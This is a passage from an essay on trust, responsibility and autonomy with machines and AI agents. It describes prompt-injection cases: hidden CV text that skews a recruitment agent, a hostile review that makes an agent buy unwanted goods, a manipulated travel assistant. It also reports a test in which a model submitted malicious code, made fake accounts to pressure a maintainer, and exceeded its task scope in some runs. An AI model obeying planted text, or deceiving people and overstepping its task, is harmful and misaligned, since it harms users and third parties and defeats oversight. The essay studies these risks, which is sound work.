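A machine that seldom fails in ordinary use is reliable, but it may not be secure against someone who wants it to fail. In *Overtrusting robots*, Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues count both reliability and security as part of trustworthiness, since a system should work as people expect and also withstand tampering from outside.

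### Why a good record does not prove security

Suppose an assistant checks invoices for a hospital's finance office and was right about 990 of the last 1,000. If the next invoice is like the earlier ones, the clerk can expect about a 1 per cent chance of error. Then, just before a supplier's £200,000 invoice arrives, a criminal changes that supplier's bank details in the records the assistant consults. The assistant finds that the details match and approves the payment. The clerk's trust was well calibrated for the other invoices but too high for this one.

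Past frequencies predict future cases only if the same process produces both, and an attacker changes the process by choosing the cases. About one ordinary invoice in a hundred exposes a weakness in the assistant, but an attacker who finds one weakness can design every invoice to exploit it.

Such attacks would barely change the assistant's overall record. If attackers target one invoice in 1,000 and succeed 80 per cent of the time, the expected number of errors per 1,000 invoices rises from 10 to about 10.8. But if an ordinary invoice is for £500, the ordinary errors put about £5,000 at risk, while the attack costs £160,000 on average. Reliance also increases the danger. If a hospital stops double-checking payments because the assistant has done well, attackers have more to gain by deceiving the assistant.

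Researchers can measure security by attacking the machine themselves. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) cites a benchmark in which 16 to 86 per cent of attacks succeeded against web agents, which browse and act online for their users. Such figures are more relevant to security than a record of ordinary use, but a real attacker may try something the researchers did not. *Harness Matters* (2026) also argues that findings in this field often apply only to the particular agents tested. Degli-Esposti and Arroyo point out in *Trustworthy humans and machines* that asking whether people trust a system means little without specifying who trusts it, for which attributes and against what adversary.

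### Three ways to exploit trust

An attacker can corrupt a machine without changing how much its user trusts it. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text that leads a recruitment agent to rank the applicant too highly. The manager has no reason to trust the agent less than before. The applicant wrongs the manager, who relied on the agent in good faith, and breaches a duty to the better candidates to compete fairly. If the supplier could have foreseen the trick and did nothing about it, it failed in a duty to protect the manager and those candidates.

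An attacker can also use the machine to deceive its user. In another scenario, a manipulated travel assistant overstates one company's prices so that the user picks a rival. The user makes the decision, but on false information, and whoever manipulated the assistant has breached the duty not to deceive. Li and colleagues argue that people are less guarded than they would be with a suspicious email, because they chose the assistant and gave it the job. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025), a compromised agent could also use what it has learned from the user's messages about their vocabulary and relationships. A human-like manner may make the deception even easier.

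The company that runs an assistant, like an outside attacker, can abuse private data. It may sell what people tell the assistant, or let staff read files they have no need to see. This breaches a duty of confidentiality to the user, and often to people who never used the assistant, such as a claimant whose bank statements an official has uploaded.

A record of accurate answers cannot reveal this kind of abuse. The hospital's assistant could be right about 990 invoices in 1,000 and still pass all 1,000 to a stranger. To deserve trust, a system must therefore also respect privacy, however well it performs. Somebody who hands over a bank statement to prove their income has accepted the risk of sharing it for that purpose only.

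### Robots that asked for access and personal information

*Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people would let an unknown robot into a locked student dormitory. The two Harvard dormitories in the study had card-operated doors and signs discouraging residents from letting others in behind them. Less than a week before the experiment, an email had warned students about thieves who got in that way. A hidden operator controlled a wheeled robot that asked passers-by at the door to let it in. In some trials, it carried cookies and the logo of Robot Grub, an invented delivery company, and said it was making a delivery. In others, it stood inside and asked to be let out.

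The study covered 108 people in 72 trials.

| Robot's request | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| To leave, without the disguise | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| To enter, without the disguise | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| To enter, as a cookie delivery | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

Groups helped the robot significantly more often than individuals did, and the disguise made a large difference to whether people on their own helped. Individuals helped the robot leave about twice as often as they helped it enter, but there were so few trials that the difference could be due to chance. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the locked door made them more careful.

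The disguise gave the robot an obvious purpose but did not show that it had permission to enter, since anyone can buy cookies and make a logo. One group asked the undisguised robot whether it had a card, received no answer and let it in anyway. In 15 trials somebody mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those trials people still helped it. The 15 trials include some where the remark came in the interview afterwards, so some people may have thought of a bomb only when the researchers asked about their concerns. Others may have assumed that the dormitory's guards would deal with any threat.

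Booth and colleagues count every successful entry as over-trust, which is too simple. One woman said she let the robot in only to share the video on Snapchat. Many people who walked past the undisguised robot did so because they couldn't see what it was for, not because they were cautious. The researchers also did not test how many people would have held the door for a human stranger. They mention an American report on airport security in which undercover agents got into restricted areas by following staff in 71 of 75 attempts, so the weakness is not limited to encounters with robots.

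*Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction* (Aroyo, Rea and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which a robot followed the routine of a social engineer, someone who manipulates people into giving away information or money. Aroyo's doctoral thesis, *Bringing Human Robot Interaction towards Trust and Social Engineering*, gives the details. Each of 61 Italian participants was alone in a room with iCub, a humanoid robot. It chatted with them for three to five minutes and asked for details such as their birthplace and the names of their partner and pets. Websites use many of these details in security questions for people who have forgotten a password. Ninety-two per cent of the participants answered every question.

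Participants then had 20 minutes to find five hidden eggs for a prize of €7.50. The robot's hints were always correct, and people came to depend on them. Of those who couldn't find the first egg where iCub had pointed, about half returned to the robot for another hint and the rest searched elsewhere. By the fifth egg, everyone who couldn't find it where iCub had pointed returned to the robot.

The 37 participants who found all five eggs could keep the prize or look for a sixth egg. They would double their money if they found it and lose everything if they didn't. iCub encouraged them to try. All 37 gambled, including 16 who had scored above 90 per cent on a test of risk aversion, and 21 lost. At that success rate, the gamble was worth about €6.50 on average, a euro less than the prize they could have kept. The researchers paid everyone €15 in the end.

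The hints were good evidence that iCub could help people find eggs, but poor evidence that its advice about money was in the player's interest. In the same way, the 990 correct invoices were poor evidence about the one a criminal had tampered with. A swindler could build up a long record of honest help before asking for anything.

The participants were not necessarily foolish, though, because they had signed a consent form that promised confidentiality, and a research institute is a safer place to answer personal questions than the street. They also rated the questions as fairly unintrusive (2.4 out of 7). Nobody was offered the gamble without the robot's encouragement, so it is unclear how many would have gambled anyway, though 62 per cent of the gamblers said that iCub had influenced them. Five participants said they felt freer to talk to a robot because it could not judge them or have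 hidden motives. Even if that is true of the robot, the people who can read its recordings may have hidden motives.

### AI agents and hostile content

AI agents read web pages, emails and documents written by strangers, some of whom want to misdirect the agents. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) demonstrates an attack in which a user asks for nothing riskier than a summary of product reviews, and a hostile review causes the agent to buy something the user did not intend to. *Harness Matters* names hostile instructions and deceptive page design as the main practical risks to such agents.

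Li and colleagues tested whether users notice when an agent has gone wrong. They asked 303 people to carry out three tasks each with agents that the researchers had compromised. The tasks included choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report and answering emails. Beforehand, 97 per cent expressed moderate or high trust in AI to do tasks correctly, and about three-quarters said they often checked its output. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted an answer of "unsure" as noticing.

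| Warning | Noticed something unusual |
|---|---|
| One notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every reply | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the task | 25.0% |

Only 2.7 per cent could correctly describe what had happened. Even with the alert, which appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, three-quarters of users remained unaware. Knowing a task was risky did not help much. Participants rated errors in the medical task as the most serious (4.33 out of 5) but noticed only 7.3 per cent of the attacks in it.

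Li and colleagues also report an "expert's paradox", in which professionals with technical expertise noticed less often than other users (6.8 against 9.6 per cent with the notice at the start). The groups were small enough that this difference could be due to chance. The paper also gives inconsistent sizes for the three warning groups, roughly 100 each in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another, so the exact percentages may be unreliable. Participants might have checked more carefully if they had had real patients or employers to worry about. The experiment used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, but that matters less than it would in a test of how easily agents go wrong, because the researchers were studying whether people notice when an agent has gone wrong.

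Sometimes the trust at stake belongs to someone other than the user. In October 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported on a test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The task was a simulated hacking challenge, and nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off safeguards that normally limit what the model can do. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

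The maintainer had never chosen to work with the agent and was relying on other contributors to be who they claimed to be. Better calibration might have led the testers to restrict the agent sooner, but the maintainer could not restrict it. AISI's *Incident Report* found no evidence of real-world harm, but noted that in several cases safety depended on people's vigilance instead of a technical barrier. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. As in the original incident, the model often concluded that the people it was targeting were simulated, and it gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. Asking a model whether an action would be harmful is therefore a weak safeguard.

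### Whether users should trust machines less

In the study by Li and colleagues, the participants who noticed something wrong had started out with slightly less trust than the others (3.68 against 3.96 out of 5). This is some evidence that users should trust machines less. But the study did not test whether lowering people's trust would make them notice more, and a general distrust of machines has drawbacks.

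Suppose the hospital clerk would judge 950 of 1,000 invoices correctly without the assistant. If the clerk stopped using it, ordinary errors would rise from 10 to 50, to avoid perhaps one attack. The clerk might miss that attack anyway, because the criminal altered the records that the clerk would also consult. Whenever a supplier's bank details change, the clerk would do better to phone the supplier on a number the hospital already had. This takes a few minutes and works even if the criminal has fooled the assistant. Li and colleagues similarly recommend warnings that interrupt people and make checking easy.

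It is reasonable to expect users to make checks like this one, but they can't inspect a machine's security. An official can tally how many fraud flags prove correct, but the tally won't show that somebody has altered the program's data or copied the claimants' files. Designers can test for such attacks and limit what an agent may do without approval. Employers can refuse to buy untested systems and avoid giving a system data it doesn't need. Designers and employers can prevent the harm more easily than users can, and they usually gain from people's reliance on the machine, so they should bear most of the duty to prevent attacks. This does not settle how to divide the blame after an attack has succeeded.

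### Trust as care

Degli-Esposti and Arroyo offer a more general reason for putting the duty on designers. They criticise a view of trust as control, in which people can safely trust somebody they can watch and penalise for cheating. This view suits people who understand what they see and can go elsewhere, but not a newborn baby, who depends completely on a carer and cannot check anything. Users of digital systems are in a milder version of the baby's position, because they have limited knowledge and often no convenient alternative. For example, few users read or understand companies' privacy policies, which are long and obscure.

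Degli-Esposti and Arroyo propose thinking of trust as care. The people who design and run a system should find out what those who depend on it need, and protect them even when nobody is watching. This goes beyond making the system dependable, meaning that it does what its makers intended and resists attack. An assistant that kept every file safe from intruders would be dependable, but the people who wrote its maker's policy would not be trustworthy if that policy allowed the sale of those files to advertisers.

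A sceptic could reply that care is hard to verify, since even a company that sells personal data can say it cares. A company that does care may be paternalistic, deciding what is good for its users without asking them. Degli-Esposti and Arroyo answer the charge of paternalism by requiring designers to keep talking with users. To hold designers to their duty, they suggest professional codes, review by other experts and audits by anonymous outside teams, backed by stronger enforcement.

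Reviews and audits are still forms of control, but people who understand the system carry them out on behalf of those who don't. This weakens the contrast between care and control, but not the proposal itself. Care better describes what designers owe to people who depend on them, and control is a way to make sure they provide it. Experts may be lenient when they review colleagues in their own industry, so an independent regulator should also be able to inspect the system. A claimant who must hand over bank statements to get a benefit can't examine the department's servers or take the claim elsewhere. The published results of a security audit may mean little to that claimant, but a regulator could use them to make the department fix the faults.

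## Responsibility for what people and machines do together

A regulator can make a department fix a faulty program, but a claimant who lost money because of it may also want to know who was responsible. Suppose the fraud program flags an honest claimant. The official, with forty requests to clear, refuses the advance without opening the file, and the claimant falls behind with the rent. The official, the department and the supplier that built the program could all bear some responsibility, though not necessarily of the same kind.

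### Kinds of responsibility

Someone is causally responsible for a harm if their actions helped cause it. They are morally responsible if they deserve blame for it, or at least owe others an explanation. They are legally responsible, or liable, if the law can make them pay for it or punish them. A postman who delivers a refusal letter helps cause the resulting harm but does nothing wrong, and a company may have to pay for a defect even if it took every care to avoid it.

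Moral responsibility requires more than causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists conditions that most accounts share, including some control over the outcome and knowledge of the possible consequences.

People can also be responsible for a task that lies ahead, as a lifeguard is responsible for watching the pool before anyone gets into trouble. A manager who took over the benefits office yesterday deserves no blame for last month's refusals, but is now responsible for preventing more.

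| | Official | Department | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Refused the advance | Adopted the program and set the workload | Chose the data and the score that triggers a flag |
| Moral | Some blame for not opening the file, less if there was no time | Blame if it knew that staff could not check the flags | Blame if it hid the error rate or never measured it |
| Legal | Usually no personal liability, but perhaps discipline at work | Usually answers for the decision and must correct it after a successful appeal | Depends on the contract and on product law |
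| Task ahead | Read the evidence before refusing | Give staff time and keep track of wrong refusals | Test the program and disclose its limits |

The legal entries are rough and vary between countries. The vocabulary varies too. Cañas (2022) points out in *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents* that the Spanish word *responsabilidad* covers accountability, responsibility and liability, which causes confusion when Spanish speakers discuss the subject in English.

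### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that there are harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible, and they call these responsibility gaps. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts with ordinary machines. An operator can learn from the manual what a machine will do, and accepts responsibility for the results by using it as the manual describes. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

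Matthias thinks that machines that learn on the job break this arrangement. One example is a lift that studies the traffic in an office tower and adjusts its own behaviour. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its settings since leaving the factory. Nor was the fault an ordinary defect, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. The argument is roughly this:

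1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it and can foresee what it will do.
2. Nobody has enough control or foresight over some of the things that learning machines do.
3. Nobody is therefore responsible for those things.

We could avoid the gap by giving up such machines, but Matthias thinks this is unrealistic because simpler programs cannot do the same work.

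The argument applies better to the lift than to many current systems. If a fraud program changes only when engineers update it, they can test the exact version that officials will use. But they can't tell from its internal numbers why it produces a given result, as they could from a list of written rules, so testing may miss a weakness.

### Earlier control and foreseeable risks

The usual objection to the claim about control is that people can exercise control earlier. A driver who falls asleep has no control at the moment of the crash, but could have stopped for a rest an hour before. The lift's manufacturer could have limited every wait to five minutes, whatever the lift had learned about traffic, and the department could have forbidden officials to refuse anyone because of a flag alone.

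Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but calls this a different point. The manufacturer would then be answering for selling a risky lift, not for that particular half-hour. The distinction may not matter much to the executive, who has somebody to complain to either way.

Sometimes nobody can check the machine when it acts. Matthias describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas with no experienced pathologist, where requiring an expert to confirm each result would defeat the purpose. But the program's designers still decided how it should err, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer cancers. That may have been the right choice, and they can explain and defend it to a healthy patient frightened by a false diagnosis.

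People can also be responsible for a risk without knowing who will suffer from it. Matthias considers the objection that engineers can predict a machine's errors statistically, and correctly answers that statistics can't rule out any particular error. But in the earlier example of a fraud test that flagged 140 claims, anyone who had done the arithmetic would have expected about 95 of them to be honest, even though nobody could have named the honest claimants in advance. A department that refused all 140 could not call the wrong refusals unforeseeable.

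Responsibility is harder to assign when the harm is of a new kind. The British testers whose AI agent deceived a software maintainer might say that they had not expected it to, but they had chosen to run it without the usual safeguards. After their report, the next team will have less of an excuse. Responsibility gaps caused by lack of foresight should therefore be most common when people first use a type of machine, and become rarer as they learn how it fails.

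Someone could accept responsibility in advance even where nobody has enough control or foresight to be blameworthy. The philosopher John Danaher calls this "responsibilization". *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* applies it to radiologists who defer to a program whose reasoning they cannot inspect. A radiologist might promise to answer for the diagnosis no matter who or what made the mistake. This gives the patient someone to turn to, but it does not make the radiologist guilty of the error. A junior doctor who would lose their job by declining has not really volunteered. Hospitals and suppliers are better placed to make such promises, because they gain more from the program and can afford to compensate patients.

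### Floridi's distributed responsibility

Harm can also come from several people doing things that seem harmless. Suppose an engineer sets a low threshold for flags, expecting staff to check them all. A planner gives each official forty requests a day because the program does most of the work. The officials follow the flags because everyone else seems to trust them. Together they cause honest claimants to be turned away, which none of them intended.

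Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, defines a distributed moral action as a good or bad result of actions that are each morally neutral. Floridi proposes identifying the harm, tracing the network of people and machines that caused it, and treating every member as fully responsible by default, whatever they intended. Members who can show that they played no part are excused. The network then changes its behaviour, and the process repeats until the results are acceptable. Floridi models this on strict liability in law, under which the operator of a nuclear plant, for instance, is liable for damage even if no one proves negligence.

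Two Dutch rulings show how this could work. Cyclists in the Netherlands may ride two abreast but not three. In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled that when a third cyclist joins a pair, all three are fully responsible, because any of them can easily correct the violation. On one river, boats could moor up to three abreast. In 1931 the court ruled that when a fourth boat tied up beside three others, only the fourth was responsible, because the others could not easily move. By this standard, the department resembles the cyclists, since it can change the workload or the rules on refusals. An official who can do neither is more like one of the first three boats.

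Floridi accepts that responsibility without fault can be unfair, but replies that people will know the rule in advance and that its purpose is to prevent harm, not to punish. This reply works well as a defence of making a company pay for repairs but poorly as a defence of blame, because people don't deserve blame for something they can't prevent just because we warned them. Floridi also worries that the rule could make people too cautious. Officials who feared it might demand more documents than they need, and claimants would wait longer for their money.

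Dividing the responsibility is also difficult. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* objects that calling responsibility distributed does not tell us who bears how much, especially when nobody knows everyone's contribution. Its example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began producing racist comments in 2016 after interacting with Twitter users. One analysis mainly blamed the people who designed and released it, but it is not obvious that the users were much less responsible. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* adds that the firms behind an automated car often have no clear hierarchy, so we cannot simply hold whoever is in command responsible.

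One way round this is to assign different kinds of responsibility instead of percentages. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* suggests that a weapon's designer might compensate the victims, the commander who used it might lose a promotion, and others might face criminal charges. In the benefits case, the supplier could pay for errors it should have found, the department could reverse the refusals and apologise, and the official could face discipline only for ignoring evidence they had time to read.

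Cañas proposes that when two people work together, each is responsible for the other's actions only if they supervise each other, and extends this to people working with AI. In DWP's actual arrangement, officials do not know that a program referred a request, so they cannot supervise the program. On this view, they are responsible for their own decisions on payment but not for the program's choice of whom to investigate.

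### Four gaps instead of one

So far, "the gap" has meant that there is no one to blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) calls this a culpability gap and distinguishes it from three others.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Every party has a good excuse for a wrong refusal |
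| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own decisions to others | The official cannot say what the flag meant or why it was persuasive |
| Public accountability | A public body that explains itself to citizens | The department cannot or will not say how the program selects people |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to act on it | The engineers think only about accuracy and assume that fairness is the department's job |

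All of these gaps can arise without machines that learn. Large organisations created culpability gaps long before AI, because so many people contribute to a decision that each can blame somebody else. Public accountability can fail even when everyone knows which department is in charge. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how power in public offices has shifted from the staff who meet citizens to software engineers and data analysts whom citizens never see. They cite Virginia Eubanks's account of benefit systems in some US states, where private contractors could not or would not explain the errors.

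A remedy for one gap may leave the others open. A department that compensates a claimant without explaining the refusal closes none of the accountability gaps. A clear explanation may satisfy the claimant but won't help the next one unless somebody changes the program. *Find the Gap* proposes to shift the emphasis from blame for the past to making the people behind these systems act more responsibly in future. This would help later claimants, but one who has already lost the rent money can fairly ask for more.

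Some philosophers think that culpability gaps matter little. Simpson and Müller (2016), whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare AI to a bridge. A bridge occasionally collapses although its builders took every reasonable precaution, and we accept that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for AI if its makers had reduced the risk as far as technically feasible, both overall and for each person exposed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that this assumes we know what reasonable care means for AI, which lawyers are debating. Their answer does not refute the comparison, but it does limit its use for now. Engineers have building codes for bridges, and until something similar exists for fraud programs, a supplier's claim to have taken every reasonable precaution is hard to assess.

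### The moral crumple zone

People may also blame the wrong person, or blame the right one too much. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, the part that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of those who built or managed it.

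Elish's main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level they needed to know, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe and chosen not to shut down the reactor.

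Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote in its report that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that the focus on their mistakes drew attention away from the people who had designed the control room and run the plant.

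A crumple zone is in one sense the opposite of a responsibility gap, because somebody does get the blame. But a gap may encourage people to create a crumple zone. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Danaher's warning that people who want someone to blame may look for a scapegoat. In the benefits office, the most likely scapegoat is the official who signed the refusal.

### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency.

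The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not decide legal guilt, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing how it classified her, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system drove, and had reduced the crew from two people to one. The driver had been looking at a phone and braked too late.

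The board named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors, along with Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

The legal results were less balanced. Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. In 2020 prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

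Matthias's argument does not fit this case well, because several people had control before the crash and a pedestrian crossing in the wrong place is easy to foresee. Elish's idea fits better, but only in part. The driver could have watched the road and chose not to, so some blame was fair. But Uber had given one person the job of watching the road for hours while the car drove itself, which people do badly. In interviews that Cañas cites, 12 human factors specialists almost unanimously named poor human monitoring as the main problem with automation. Uber paid compensation, but only the driver was convicted of a crime, although the company had more power to make the tests safe.

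### Experiments on blame for car crashes

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested how people divide blame between a human and a machine driving the same car. Participants read stories in which the main driver steered and the second driver was supposed to step in if the main driver made a mistake. In some stories, the second driver wrongly took over and swerved into a pedestrian, and participants put most of the blame on that driver, whether human or machine.

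In other stories, the main driver failed to avoid a pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, much as in Tempe. Participants blamed the human more than the machine in all five studies, but the size of the difference varied greatly.

| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra points for the human (scale of 0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short stories | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short stories | 17.5 |
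| 3 | 389 | Stories with a choice between hitting one person and hitting five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper articles | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US | Realistic newspaper articles | 2.6 |

In the first three studies, these figures combine ratings of blame with ratings of how far each driver caused the death.

Awad and colleagues fear that juries will be too lenient towards carmakers, and suggest that federal safety rules may be necessary. Their experiments give only modest support for the prediction about juries, though the rules may still be a good idea. The representative sample produced the smallest difference, 2.6 points, and a jury would hear days of evidence instead of reading one article. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) even reports a tendency to blame the machine driver more, whichever role it had.

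Having a human in the car reduced blame for the machine more than making the machine the backup did. In the first study, participants gave a machine 68 points of blame when machines filled both roles, 57.2 when it was the main driver with a human as backup, and 53.4 when it was the backup to a human, although the cars moved in exactly the same way. A company could therefore reduce the blame it faces by putting a person in the car, even one who can do little to make it safer.

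Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, asked whether people blame a driver less for a crash when the driver had little chance to react. Their 250 participants read about a car that had driven itself well for a long time, then suddenly signalled the driver to take over. The driver didn't, and the car crashed. Depending on the version, the driver had been watching the road, using the entertainment system or daydreaming.

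Participants understood that distracted drivers were less aware of the road and less able to avoid the crash, but still held them mainly responsible. On a 100-point scale, they rated the car's responsibility about 65 points lower than the driver's, and the manufacturer's about 56 points lower. They did not shift any blame to the car or the manufacturer when the driver was less able to act.

This can be reasonable when the driver chose to read the news, since people can lose control through their own fault. But participants judged daydreamers about as harshly, and people tend to daydream during dull supervision whether or not they choose to. The questions were also about responsibility in general, so some participants may have meant that watching the road was the driver's job. They could still think that the manufacturer had given the driver a job that people can't do well.

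### Punishment after following AI advice

Courts have shown little sympathy for people who behave badly on a machine's advice and might hope to share the blame with it. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) mention fines of $1,000 to $15,000 for lawyers who relied on AI-generated advice.

Their own experiment measured how much ordinary people would pay to punish someone. Decision-makers could keep 100 points, worth £4, or keep 60 and give 40 to a programme that offsets carbon emissions. Some first read advice, written by a person or by GPT-4, that recommended either the selfish or the generous option. Then 633 people, representative of the US population, judged these choices. They knew what the advice recommended and whether a person or GPT-4 had written it, but did not see the text. They could spend up to 20 of their own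 points on punishment, and each point they spent took three from the decision-maker.

| Advice before a selfish choice | Average points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| None | 5.41 |
| Be selfish, from a person | 4.35 |
| Be selfish, from AI | 4.33 |
| Be generous, from a person | 6.21 |
| Be generous, from AI | 6.03 |

Selfish advice from the AI was a partial excuse, cutting the average penalty from about 65p to 52p. The same advice from a person excused people just as much. Ignoring generous advice increased the penalty.

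Participants also divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser, from 0 (all the decision-maker's) to 100 (all the adviser's). When someone had followed selfish advice, the average was 37.8 for a human adviser and 35.7 for the AI. People held the decision-maker mainly responsible in both cases, and slightly more so, by about two points, when the adviser was an AI. The researchers treat this part of the study as exploratory. Tolmeijer and colleagues also found that people assigned less responsibility to an AI expert than to a human one, but the difference was much larger in their drone simulation.

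The finding about punishment is stronger because real money was at stake and the sample was large, but its scope is narrow. Participants could punish only the decision-maker, so we don't know whether they would have fined the company behind the AI. Keeping an extra £1.60 is also a much smaller wrong than refusing someone the money for their rent.

### Feeling responsible and checking the machine

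Responsibility may also affect what people do before anything goes wrong. Employers often assume that staff who feel responsible for a decision will check the machine more carefully. The best support for this is the study of automation bias in which holding people accountable for accuracy reduced their errors. But expecting to justify a decision is not quite the same as feeling responsible for it. Tolmeijer and colleagues' drone simulation provides little evidence about the effect of feeling responsible, because it did not vary how responsible people felt.

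Fear of blame could even make people check less. In the punishment experiment, people who had followed selfish advice lost less money than people who had acted selfishly without advice. An official who expects similar treatment has a reason to follow the program and keep a record of it. Awad and colleagues mention a suspicion that some judges rely too much on risk scores because the scores make them less responsible if a released defendant commits a crime. To encourage checking, a department would have to hold officials accountable for examining the evidence, not only for overruling a flag that turned out to be right.

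The opposite influence is also plausible, because people who trust a machine may feel that its mistakes are not theirs. Operators in the pasteurisation experiments monitored trusted controllers less, but perhaps only because they thought checking was a waste of time. In the die-roll experiments, people cheated more when a machine did the reporting, which fits the idea that delegation weakens felt responsibility. But these experiments did not test whether greater trust in the machine increased the effect.

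Leib, Köbis and Soraperra cite earlier work in which people felt they shared as much responsibility with an AI adviser as with a human one. But they also cite a study in which experienced managers preferred human advice to an algorithm's when they wanted to share responsibility for a decision. Perhaps the managers thought colleagues would accept a consultant's advice as a justification more readily than a program's. Neither finding compares people who trust a machine a lot with people who trust it little.

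There is limited evidence that accountability makes people check a machine's work more, and mostly indirect evidence that trusting the machine makes them feel less responsible. An experiment could test both by randomly varying the machine's track record and who must answer for its errors, then counting how many files people open to check its work and asking them, before they learn the outcome, how responsible they feel.

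Trust can reduce a person's control over a machine even if they still feel responsible for what it does. When a reliable machine fails, someone who has stopped watching it needs time to understand what is happening, and may not have enough. Participants in Beckers and colleagues' study recognised this and still blamed the driver. If an employer relies on the threat of blame to keep staff alert, staff may still miss the same errors and also take the blame for them. Shorter shifts and fewer cases per person would do more to make checking possible.

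## Autonomy of the machine and of the person

Giving staff time to check a program helps only if they still have something to decide. A machine's autonomy is how much it decides or does without a person's approval. A person's autonomy is their capacity to decide for reasons they have examined and accept as their own. Giving a machine more autonomy can either reduce or increase a person's autonomy.

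An official with 40 requests and an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. Suppose the department lets the fraud program pay the 25 simplest requests by itself. The official now has 32 minutes for each of the other 15, which is enough to read the file, phone the claimant and consider whether a refusal would be fair. Both the program and the official have more autonomy. But if the manager then adds 25 difficult requests from another office, the official is back to 12 minutes each and will probably follow the program's flags more often than before. The program has the same autonomy in both cases, but the official's depends on how the manager uses the time saved.

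### From detecting to acting

Engineers often describe machine autonomy as a series of steps. In the benefits office, four of them might look like this:

| Step | What the program does | What the official does |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Picks out unusual requests | Works out what is wrong, if anything, and decides |
| Advice | Also suggests refusing | Makes and enters the decision |
| Consent | Fills in "refuse" on the form | Confirms or changes it before it takes effect |
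| Veto | Refuses the request | Can step in to stop or reverse the refusal |

A ten-level scale of automation associated with Sheridan runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. The scale separates two arrangements that people often call a veto. At level 6, the person has a limited time to stop the machine before it acts, while at level 7, the machine acts and then tells the person. The difference matters a great deal when nobody can undo the action.

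### Four levels in a reconnaissance task

*Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) compared the four steps in a simulated military mission. Its "veto" step was level 7, so participants could correct a decision only after the machine had made it. The 41 participants had an average age of 24, and more than half had never flown a drone. Each supervised four drones that photographed soldiers in a desert town. Each soldier had to be classified as friendly, enemy or neutral, and at the end of the five-minute mission the participant chose an enemy-free route for a supply convoy.

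Every participant flew one mission at each level, in varying order. The drones were about 92 per cent reliable throughout. In each mission they missed two targets, and at the three higher levels they also mislabelled two. Participants knew that the drones would make mistakes about one time in ten.

| | Detection | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
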